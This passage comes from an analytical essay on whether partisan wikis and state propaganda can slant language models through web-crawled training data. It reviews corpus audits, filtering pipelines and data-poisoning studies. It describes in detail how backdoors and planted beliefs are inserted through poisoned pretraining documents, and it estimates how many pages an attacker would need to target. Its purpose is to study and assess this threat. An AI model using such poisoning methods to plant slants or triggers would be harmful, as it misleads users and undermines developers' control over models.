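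The 40,000 pages were spread over many crawls, and even if all of them had been in one crawl of two billion pages, they would have made up one page in 50,000. That count is not enough to support DFRLab's expectation that this material will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The network could still affect responses on topics that few other sites cover, but the audit doesn't measure its share of the text on any topic.

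Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Their sites load articles with JavaScript, which CCBot doesn't run, and DFRLab found no article text in the archived pages it spot-checked. The same sites carried paid press releases as ordinary HTML, which CCBot did capture. One, from the state broadcaster CGTN, advertised a documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War, and Llama reproduced it almost verbatim. Wikis have an advantage here because their standard software serves articles as ordinary HTML. Glassbridge apparently gave up that advantage by accident.

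Reliable Russian News belongs to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. Llama reproduced no text from the site, although nearly 10,000 of its pages were archived. It did reproduce the RT article, which was archived at least 17 times. The number of pages from a site seems to be a poor guide to what a model will reproduce. Repetition of the same words may matter more, and DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving of the RT article explains the result.

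### What a completion test can show

A long, exact completion is strong evidence that a text was in the training data. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) give the example of a problem from a well-known mathematics set. A model that receives only "Jerica is" and continues with "twice Louis' age" has very likely seen the problem before. Longer matches are more convincing. A model with an 80% chance of guessing each token of an unfamiliar article would have a $0.8^{100}$ chance, or about one in five billion, of getting 100 in a row right.

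A match doesn't show which page the model learned the text from. Other sites may have reposted the RT article. DFRLab credits its image of the CGTN release to PR Newswire, a service that distributes announcements to many outlets, so Llama may never have trained on the Glassbridge copy. A match also doesn't show that the text changed the model's ordinary answers. A model can complete a propaganda article and still describe its claims as false when asked about them.

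A model's failure to recite a text is harder to interpret, because models can repeat only a small part of their training text word for word, mostly passages that occurred many times. Llama could have trained on all 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, absorbed some of their framing and still been unable to recite any of them. DFRLab, however, takes its failure with that site as a sign that Doppelgänger has made little progress in compromising language models. DFRLab also doesn't report how many articles it tried from each source, so its success rate can't be calculated.

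The test would be even less reliable for text from these wikis. A model might continue a quoted chatbot answer correctly because it writes much like the chatbot, especially if the answer is short and full of stock phrases. A model could also complete many Grokipedia articles because it has read Wikipedia. A fair test would use passages that only the wiki contains and compare them with similar passages published after the model's training ended.

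### Who blocks crawlers, and what remains

A partisan wiki's share of the archive also depends on how many other sites block the archive's crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites. By September 2025, 10.6% of the sites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot and 9.5% blocked CCBot. Popular sites were more likely to block crawlers, and about a quarter of the top thousand blocked GPTBot.

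The differences among news outlets were much larger. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning and accuracy.

| Rating of outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

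The obvious explanation is commercial. A newspaper that sells subscriptions loses out when an AI company copies its work without paying, whereas a site run mainly to spread particular views gains readers. Most partisan wikis are closer to the second case, though nobody appears to have surveyed their robots.txt files. Some large publishers, including the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, block other AI crawlers while allowing OpenAI's under licensing deals, so their text may be missing from Common Crawl but still be in OpenAI's corpus.

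To see whether blocking had changed the mix, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti rated sites differently, by which registered American voters had shared links to them on Twitter. They call a site hyperpartisan if Democrats or Republicans shared it far more than the other side did. Among about 15,000 rated domains, 18.5% of the balanced ones blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those popular with Democrats and 7.0% of those popular with Republicans. Between 2020 and 2025, hyperpartisan sites' share of FineWeb's text rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. These must be percentages of the text from rated sites, since 31% of the whole corpus would be implausibly high.

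Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the rise, but a rough calculation suggests that it could have caused most of it. Suppose that all sites are the same size, that none of them blocked crawlers at first, and that 7% of the hyperpartisan sites and 18.5% of the balanced ones then left. The hyperpartisan share would become

$$\frac{0.277\times0.93}{0.277\times0.93+0.723\times0.815}\approx0.304$$

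or 30.4%. The match with 31.0% is partly luck, because sites differ enormously in size and these blocking rates are for GPTBot. It does show that even a large gap in blocking produces only a modest change in the mix. The paper's discussion gives far bigger increases in hyperpartisan text, of 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right, for a comparison of the periods before and after 2023. They are hard to reconcile with the yearly figures.

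"Hyperpartisan" is also a misleading name for some of these sites. Word pairs that were unusually common in the left-wing group included "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the US medical research agency. These pairs seem to come from universities and research bodies whose pages Democrats share. Typical pairs in the right-wing group included "Jesus" with "God" and "pro" with "life". Part of the shift may therefore be towards university and church websites, which is less alarming than a shift towards propaganda.

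Li and colleagues found a larger change in state media. They divided state outlets into those whose governments control their content, such as RT, and independent ones, such as the BBC. In FineWeb's English crawls, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures use the outlets' 2025 labels for every year. With 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump, which began in late 2024, to publishers opting out. The number of pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

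State media's total share of all pages fell over the same period, from 0.36% to 0.19%. Combining the figures shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of the crawl to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to just over 0.01%. A model trained on the later crawls would get only slightly more government-controlled news, but far less independent public broadcasting to balance it. The same could happen to coverage of an obscure subject like the border treaty if the two newspapers that covered it both block CCBot and the nationalist wiki does not.

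The risk is greater in languages with little text online. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. Controlled outlets supply more than half of those pages in each language. A partisan wiki in such a language could become a noticeable part of the corpus without many articles.

### What audits have found in the corpora

The first audits covered C4, a corpus that Google made by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 archive. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues examined its 156 billion tokens and found much more text from patents and US military websites than they expected. Some of the patents were machine translations, so machine-generated text was already entering the training data of language models years before ChatGPT.

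The *Washington Post* ranked C4's sources by size in 2023. Gizmodo reported that Google's patent site came first, with 0.46% of all tokens, and Wikipedia second, with 0.19%. RT and the right-wing American site Breitbart were both in the top 200. Wikipedia's share was roughly 300 million tokens, or about one in 500. A partisan wiki with a hundredth of Wikipedia's text would have supplied about one token in 50,000, if the crawler and filters had treated both alike.

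By August 2025, researchers could search much larger corpora for particular phrases. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy built an index of a Swiss project's filtered version of FineWeb-2 in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, described in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025). They tested it with lists of insults, and one of the top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut up" was an article from Kamelopedia, a joke encyclopedia. Wiki pages that don't claim to be reliable can evidently remain in a corpus after filtering.

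They also searched samples of FineWeb-Edu, a set of FineWeb pages selected for educational value, for "vaccines cause autism". One of the five best exact matches came from InfoWars, but the text was an Associated Press report about parents suing over vaccines. Two other matches rejected the claim. Counting how often a phrase appears, or how many pages come from a notorious site, therefore doesn't measure how much of a corpus argues for a claim.

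The most polluted text in any of these audits is Chinese. For *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues sampled 11 open corpora. They used software to pick out frequently repeated strings of characters, and a language model to sort these into normal content and polluted categories such as pornography and gambling. The polluted share ranged from 0.50% in one corpus to 83.38% in another. In Common Crawl's own Chinese pages, it was 79.52% in February 2026, up from 38.01% a year earlier.

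Zhang and colleagues based these figures only on strings of at least three Chinese characters, not on pages, and spam sites repeat long stock phrases far more than ordinary writers do. They didn't try to measure political slant, which they say depends on whole sentences. Still, the range suggests that a model's training text depends heavily on which corpus its developers choose, even when much of the material comes from the same archive.

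None of these audits includes a figure for a partisan wiki, and searches found no published counts for Conservapedia, Metapedia or RationalWiki. Search Engine Land's *Search the 15.7 million websites in Google’s C4 dataset* describes a lookup tool from the *Post* that anyone could have used in 2023 to check the older wikis' addresses. The results would have covered only text from before ChatGPT existed. Grokipedia opened in October 2025, too late for C4 and for the versions of FineWeb in these studies.

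Common Crawl's public index lists every capture of a site by address and date, so it could show whether a wiki page was crawled. Someone would still have to open the archived copies and check that they date from after the chatbot text was added. For Conservapedia's paragraph on Trump's impeachments, that means April 2023 or later.

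## What training-data filters remove and keep

Developers discard most of what crawlers collect, so a wiki page may never reach a corpus even if a crawler saves it. Many developers keep their filtering methods secret, but two open corpora are well documented. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has described every stage in making Dolma 3, the corpus for its model Olmo 3. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) does the same for FineWeb, a corpus built at the company Hugging Face.

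Dolma 3's developers started with 252.6 billion saved pages from Common Crawl's archives for 2013 to 2024, many of them saved from the same address more than once. About 3.15 billion distinct pages contributed text to the final corpus. Conservapedia's 2023 paragraph on Trump's impeachments is old enough to be in the corpus, but Grokipedia is too new.

Neither set of filters checks for accuracy or political balance. Most of the checks test whether a page looks like ordinary, well-written prose, and encyclopedia articles usually do.

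### Extracting the text

For Dolma 3, a program called Resiliparse turned each page's HTML into plain text and left out menus and other clutter. FineWeb's developers extracted the text themselves with another program, trafilatura, because Common Crawl's own plain-text files kept too many menus.

This stage would normally keep a chatbot answer in the body of an article but remove its formatting. Conservapedia prints the request for its Biden article as text, so the request would probably be kept along with the reply. If a wiki marked an answer only with a shaded box, nothing in the extracted text would separate the editor's words from the chatbot's. A footnote naming ChatGPT as the source would end up at the bottom of the text, far from the sentence it supports.

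### Blocked addresses and simple rules

Dolma 3's developers next deleted pages whose addresses contained words or parts of words from spam and pornography blocklists. FineWeb's blocklist covers adult sites. None of these lists target political sites, although some general-purpose blocklists have a category for hate sites, which could include an extremist wiki. MediaWiki puts an article's title in its address, so a word-based list could remove a wiki's article on pornography and keep the rest of the site.

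At least one extremist wiki has escaped such a blocklist. Altemir Marinas and colleagues, whose searches turned up the InfoWars page, also found an article from incels.wiki. That wiki is written from the viewpoint of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for their lack of a partner. Both pages were in a less strictly filtered version of FineWeb-Edu, so no blocklist had excluded either address.

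The other early checks on Dolma 3 were mechanical. The last column of this table is inferred from the rules, since nobody tested them on a wiki.

| Check | Share of all pages removed | Likely effect on a wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.9% | Removes a few articles with sexual titles |
| Length | 40.4% | Removes short stubs and keeps most full articles |
| Symbols and letters | 22.1% | Leaves ordinary prose alone |
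| Repetition within the page | 12.5% | Removes some lists and index pages |
| Clean-up of single lines | 2.8% | May delete a footnote that consists mostly of numbers |
| Language | 2.4% | Removes articles that are not in English |
| Odd sentences | 3.7% | May remove pages full of capitalised words |

The line clean-up can strip context from a quotation without removing the page. For example, it could delete a footnote giving the date and time of a chatbot query but keep the chatbot's answer.

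The language check uses a small classifier to estimate how likely a page is to be English, so Dolma 3 would contain almost nothing from a Russian encyclopedia like Ruwiki. Ruwiki could still appear in FineWeb-2, which covers other languages.

FineWeb has similar rules and a few of its own. One drops any page that contains a curly bracket, a sign of computer code. MediaWiki markup also uses curly brackets, so the rule would remove pages from a mirror site that displayed the raw markup.

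### Removing duplicates

Deduplication cut Dolma 3's pool from 38.7 billion pages to 9.7 billion. The developers deleted exact copies, then near-copies, keeping whichever version the crawler had saved most recently. If a wiki has a mirror, the remaining copy of an article may be the mirror's.

Penedo and colleagues give the arithmetic for near-copies in FineWeb. Their software breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words. It then computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If $s$ is the share of their combined sequences that both pages contain, each fingerprint matches with probability $s$, and so

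$$P(\text{duplicate}) = 1-(1-s^{8})^{14}$$

For a mirror page with $s=0.85$, this gives 98.8%. But suppose a wiki article and a blog post of 1,000 words each share only a 300-word chatbot answer. They have about 300 sequences in common out of 1,700, so $s$ is roughly 0.18 and the chance of a match is below one in 50,000. FineWeb would keep both pages, including both copies of the answer.

A further step in Dolma 3 finds repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, and deletes the extra copies from inside the pages. At least one copy remains, but not necessarily the one on the page that explains where the passage came from. If a blog had copied Conservapedia's five paragraphs on Biden without the request, the blog's version could be the one that survived. Several versions might also survive, because the software searched more than 50 portions of the corpus separately.

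Removing every duplicate does not always improve training data. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their crawls, the oldest crawls lost up to 90% of their text. In one crawl from 2013, the remaining tenth was worse than the deleted text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords, so they removed duplicates only within each crawl instead.

### What quality classifiers reward

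A quality classifier learns from examples that its developers chose or scored, so its scores reflect their idea of good text. None of the three classifiers below was trained on examples chosen for truth or balance.

Penedo and colleagues made FineWeb-Edu by selecting educational pages from FineWeb. They first had Meta's Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, using instructions that awarded points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing but didn't mention accuracy or bias. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Pages on history, culture and politics made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb.

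A well-organized article on the border treaty could score well under these instructions, even if it were written for nationalists. Llama might have marked down blatant propaganda anyway, because no teacher would use it, but it would have been less likely to mark down an article that listed six accurate grievances in good prose.

Three of the four sets of good examples used to train Dolma 3's quality classifier were conversations with chatbots, some real and some synthetic. The fourth came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were ordinary web pages. A wiki article might therefore score higher if it contains a long chatbot answer, though nobody has tested this.

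The developers sorted pages into 24 topics, including politics and religion, and ranked them by score within each topic. They discarded the lowest 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. A Conservapedia article on Biden would be ranked only against other political pages, many of them badly written. If it came near the top, the model would train on it several times. The developers also gave science and software much more weight than they have on the web, which probably reduced the share of politics.

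An older filter, used for OpenAI's GPT-3, did take encyclopedic prose as its standard. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from OpenAI's description by training a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. They then applied the classifier to articles from American high-school newspapers.

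Among 10,000 opinion pieces, the filter scored those about Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Pieces that were twice as long scored another 9 points higher, and those that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. Articles on a partisan wiki tend to be long, impersonal and political, so the filter would probably have favoured them over much of the web. However, topic, length and pronoun use together explained only about a third of the variation in scores.

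### Evidence from unreliable sites

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with factuality ratings of news sources and found that the two didn't correspond, so the filter could not replace a reliability check. This is the most direct test of the problem here, but it used a filter design from 2020 and news articles rather than wiki pages.

Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on FineWeb with models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passed a filter for educational content. The FineWeb-Edu models were worse at predicting text from Gab and 4chan, two forums known for far-right content, and from the "manosphere", a group of anti-feminist sites. This suggests that the filter removed a lot of similar material.

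It probably did so because of the style. The FineWeb-Edu models were also worse at predicting Reddit posts and ordinary web pages. On a sample of Common Crawl, their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.3, compared with 14.5 for the FineWeb models. A filter that removes chatty forum posts offers little protection against extremist text written like an encyclopedia. The incels.wiki article, for example, got through a version of the same filter with a lower passing score, though one article doesn't show how often this happens.

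Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that the training sets of open models contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text. They measured the mixture after filtering, so their result doesn't show whether the filters raised or lowered the share of text from right-wing sites. The overall balance is also a poor guide to obscure subjects, where one wiki may supply much of the text.

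None of these studies compared scores for a partisan wiki's articles with those for Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects. Anyone could run that comparison, because the Dolma 3 and FineWeb-Edu classifiers are public.

### How much gets through

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in comments on other people's websites would survive Dolma 3's filters. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. To run the test without posting anything, they replaced the comments in saved copies of pages with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words.

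The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time. Of the pages that still contained it, 28.8% passed the simple rules. Of those, 40.4% passed the English check, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. Multiplying the last three rates gives 5.5%, and the whole estimate is

$$P(\text{include}) = 0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or 0.13%. This is the chance that a page chosen at random from the crawl both has comments and carries the planted text into the corpus. The first factor may be too high. In another count by the same researchers, fewer than a quarter of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account.

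For a wiki's owner, the first factor is 1, which raises the estimate to about 4%. That is probably still too low for an English-language wiki, because extraction software is designed to keep a page's main text and nearly all of the wiki's articles should pass the language check. Without the extraction and language factors, the estimate is $0.288\times0.471$, or about 14%. These rates are still for pages with comments, most of which run on the blogging software WordPress, and the filters may keep encyclopedia articles at a higher or lower rate.

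The planted text made little difference to whether pages passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%, a difference that was not significant. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate. The filters score whole pages, so a short passage seldom changes the outcome. A brief chatbot quotation on a wiki would mostly pass or fail with the article around it. A long one, like Conservapedia's five paragraphs, could affect the score more.

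Deduplication had no effect in the test, but this is weak evidence because a small sample from one crawl contains few duplicates. The test also covered only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

### Rewriting by a model

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose or turn them into questions and answers. Olmo 3's midtraining included 5 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model produced from Common Crawl pages. Its developers tried other kinds of rewritten pages from the same collection but left them out because they worked worse than the originals.

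Graf and colleagues tested whether planted claims would survive such rewriting. They took 300 pages that had passed the filters and added to each a claim that one company or product was better than a rival, an example of belief manipulation. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each page in the style of Wikipedia, in pieces of up to 225 words. According to GPT-4.1, the claim was still there in 65.3% of the rewritten pages. They also tested sequences of random characters, which survived in only 1.2%.

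Both the claim and its original question-and-answer form survived in 34.3% of pages. In another 31%, the claim survived without the form. On a partisan wiki, that form may be the only sign that somebody asked a chatbot a leading question. Conservapedia's Biden reply is also longer than 225 words, so the model would rewrite at least part of it without seeing the request that explains its slant.

Rewriting could also reduce a slant. A model rewriting text in Wikipedia's style might replace the treaty editor's "betrayed" with a more neutral word. Graf and colleagues checked only whether the claim was still present, so the survival rate they reported doesn't apply to framing.

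## How much slanted text it takes to change a model

Once wiki pages have passed the filters, their effect on a model depends on how much of their text is in the training data. Some researchers measure this by counting poisoned documents. Others give the poison rate, the share of all training tokens that comes from poisoned text. The same 250 documents give a much lower poison rate in a large corpus than in a small one. This table assumes documents of 1,680 tokens, or very roughly 1,250 words.

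| Size of corpus | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.001% | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 71 | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 1,500 | 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | 60,000 | 6 million |

A hobbyist's wiki could matter if a fixed number of documents can change a model, but only an enormous site could if it takes a fixed share of the corpus. For example, poisoning 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus would take about as many documents as Grokipedia has articles, and Claude Opus 5's corpus is larger than that.

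### A backdoor from 250 documents

The success of one kind of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, trained-in behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger phrase is present. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

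Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus and repeated each combination of model size and document count three times.

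Souly and colleagues tested the backdoor by comparing the perplexity (here, the improbability) of text that a model wrote with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The extra clean text did not protect the largest model. They suggest that bigger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution by clean text.

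They found the same pattern with a different backdoor, whose trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The number needed can be higher than 250, though. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a small model to secretly use a software tool when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but no backdoor worked with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. More complicated behaviour may need more examples.

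Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive fine-tuning, which they list as an open question. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) wrongly cites them as having shown that such behaviour survives. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result more carefully, noting that the demonstrated attack aimed to produce gibberish and that the largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

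### Why a trigger is a special case

A trigger phrase has no competition. Nobody else on the web uses it, so every example the model sees teaches the same lesson. A political subject has a great deal of competition, and a crude model of learning shows how much this matters. Suppose that a language model repeats each account of a subject in proportion to how often that account occurs in the corpus. With $n_s$ slanted documents on the subject and $n_o$ others,

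$$P(\text{slanted}\mid\text{subject})\approx\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_o}$$

For a trigger, $n_o$ is zero, so the slanted share is 100% however large the corpus is. With 250 slanted articles about immigration and a million others, the share is 0.025%. A bigger corpus doesn't raise that share, because it also contains more of the other articles. The border treaty falls between these two cases, since five slanted pages and 45 others would give a share of 10%.

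Real models don't work by tallying text like this. They generalise from related subjects, and they need a certain number of examples before they learn anything, as the failure of 100 documents shows. Still, the formula suggests that a wiki's share of the text on a given subject is a more useful measure of dose than either of the usual two.

Souly and colleagues' result therefore does not show that 250 slanted articles can change a model's politics. Graf and colleagues come close to treating it that way in their study of planted comments. They set the attacker's target at 250 documents and calculate from their inclusion rate of 0.13% that the attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages. That is a reasonable estimate for planting a backdoor, if short comments work as well as the much longer documents that Souly and colleagues used. But the title of Graf and colleagues' paper is about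 propaganda, and a propagandist wants to change the answers to ordinary questions, which contain no trigger.

### Changing a preference without a trigger

An earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), tested poisoning of that kind. It uses the term "belief manipulation" for making a model favour a claim or preference in ordinary use. (This Zhang is not the one who audited Chinese corpora.) The researchers trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

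The planted beliefs covered 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. Zhang and colleagues picked a favourite product from each pair at random, but for the factual comparisons they always picked the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. They wrote 50 questions for each pair and trained the model on 40 of them with slanted answers. For the other ten, they checked which of two opposite answers the model assigned a higher probability.

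After both stages of fine-tuning, the poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers about both products and facts. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model generated a reply that called Texas slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

This counts against the argument about competition, since the web has plenty of text about Everest and the sizes of American states. But the poisoned text was also very repetitive. If Zhang and colleagues divided their 100 million poisoned tokens evenly, each pair got about a million. At around 50 tokens for a question and answer, the model would have seen each of the pair's 40 exchanges about 500 times. Deduplication would remove nearly all of those copies from most corpora. A partisan wiki would more likely have one long article on the subject, and perhaps a few others that mention it.

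Zhang and colleagues also planted three backdoors. The one that produced gibberish and the one that made the model repeat its prompt survived fine-tuning. The third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. They tried lower doses only for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001%, so that figure is not evidence about beliefs. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) wrongly lists compliance with harmful requests among the effects that lasted, and wrongly describes belief manipulation as needing a trigger.

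### What happens as the dose falls

Graf and colleagues directly varied the amount of belief manipulation. They reused three of the earlier product pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company on grounds such as comfort, cost or safety. In one, somebody asks which planes pilots prefer to fly, and the answer is Boeing's.

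Graf and colleagues used 40 of the 60 as poison and kept the other 20 for testing. Each training run contained poison about only one pair of companies. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on web text from Dolma 3, at about 40 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on chat and safety conversations that contained no poison.

The score is the share of test questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no slant would score about 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the rise over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs.

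| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

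At the highest dose, the largest base model favoured the planted company on 71.5% of the questions, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. A dose one hundredth as large still shifted the rate by 11.2 points. The two higher doses gave almost the same result, probably because the model had little left to learn from the same 40 exchanges. A dose of 0.1% in a 52-billion-token corpus is 52 million tokens, enough to repeat each exchange about 25,000 times. New articles that argued for the company in other ways might have raised the rate further.

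The larger models also trained on more text, so the same poison rate meant more poisoned tokens. Comparing models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens gives a different result.

| Poisoned tokens, approximately | Smaller base model | Larger base model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 and 284,000 | 9.5 points (65 million, 0.01%) | 11.1 points (709 million, 0.001%) |
| 600,000 and 520,000 | 16.0 points (150 million, 0.01%) | 11.2 points (1.3 billion, 0.001%) |
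| 2.6 million and 2.8 million | 18.6 points (65 million, 0.1%) | 17.6 points (709 million, 0.01%) |
| 6 million and 5.2 million | 20.1 points (150 million, 0.1%) | 18.7 points (1.3 billion, 0.01%) |

The poison rate differs tenfold within each row, but three of the four pairs of shifts are close. So the number of poisoned tokens seems to predict the shift in these base models better than their share of the training data does, even though there is no trigger. Graf and colleagues don't make this comparison.

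A likely reason is that the rest of the training text did little to counter the poison. The clean models showed almost no preference between the companies, so the ordinary web text either rarely compared them or favoured each about equally often. The same may be true of the obscure treaty. But a model would have learned a great deal about immigration or abortion from other text, and the amount of that text grows with the corpus.

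How much text a propagandist would need depends heavily on whether the number of slanted tokens matters or their share of the corpus. Suppose a propagandist wants to match the 11.2-point shift in the largest base model using comments of about 50 tokens each. If the number matters, the required 520,000 tokens would take about 10,000 surviving comments. At the 0.13% inclusion rate, the propagandist would have to try to plant comments on about 8 million pages. If the share matters, a ten-trillion-token corpus would need two million surviving comments, which means trying about 1.5 billion pages, at least half of a monthly Common Crawl. Even 8 million pages is about 40 times the estimate based on backdoors. A wiki's owner controls far fewer pages, though each is much more likely to be included.

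### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning erased most of the shift. In the largest model at the highest dose, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, about 14% of its original size. The smallest model kept 40%. At 709 million parameters, the highest dose left a smaller shift than either lower dose, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise. The three pairs had only 60 test questions in total, so 2.6 points is equivalent to fewer than two changed answers. However, all 15 shifts after fine-tuning are positive. They aren't independent, because the three doses at each size share one clean model, but such a consistent pattern makes it likely that some of the shift remained.

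The format of the poisoned text also affected how much of the shift survived fine-tuning. The results above come from poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tried a version marked only with "Q" and "A", and one without any markers. At the highest dose, all three moved the largest base model by 18 to 19 points. After fine-tuning, 2.6 points of the shift remained with the conversation format, 2.2 with the Q and A format, and −0.3, or no effect, with the unmarked version. The unmarked version is the closest of the three to encyclopedia prose, though it still consists of a question and an answer.

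Part of the fading may come from how Graf and colleagues ran the test. They questioned each base model in the same format as its poisoned training text, but questioned the tuned models in a chat format. A tuned model might have kept the association but shown it less readily in a format that differed from that text. The test also compares only the probabilities of two one-sided answers. An assistant that has learned to reply that both carmakers have their strengths might never write either answer, and the test would not show what it writes instead.

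The earlier experiment, in which planted beliefs outlasted two stages of fine-tuning, used larger models, different fine-tuning data and five chat formats for its poison. Any of these could explain why more of the effect seems to have survived there. Nobody has repeated one team's experiment with the other's fine-tuning data, which would be a fairly cheap way to test whether the data made the difference.

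Model size is the hardest of these differences to judge. In Graf and colleagues' results, larger models retained proportionally less of the poison, which is reassuring if the trend continues. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger models retained backdoors more strongly, although its researchers planted them during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern for belief manipulation. The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest with planted beliefs had 7 billion. Commercial models also go through much longer fine-tuning, often with training on political questions, which might remove a slant more thoroughly or replace it with another.

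A slant that fades in the assistant is still present in the base model. Some developers publish their base models, which other people then fine-tune. Someone who fine-tuned one on a small set of conversations, none of them about contested subjects, might remove less of the slant.

Slanted text in the fine-tuning data would be a bigger problem. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with prompts in African American Vernacular English, which they paired with toxic, stereotyped answers. When these pairs made up 1% of the data, or about 40 examples in 4,000, a model with a billion parameters gave markedly more toxic answers to prompts in that dialect. Its answers to prompts in standard American English changed much less, so the dialect acted as a kind of trigger. A partisan wiki would not normally have this access, because developers choose or commission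 most of their fine-tuning conversations.

### A theory of dilution

If the damage from poison fell in step with the poison rate, a wiki that made up a millionth of a corpus could safely be ignored. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, give reasons to think that the relationship varies. They study general damage, not slant or backdoors, and measure it by how much poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text. For a poison rate $\epsilon$, their training runs approximately follow

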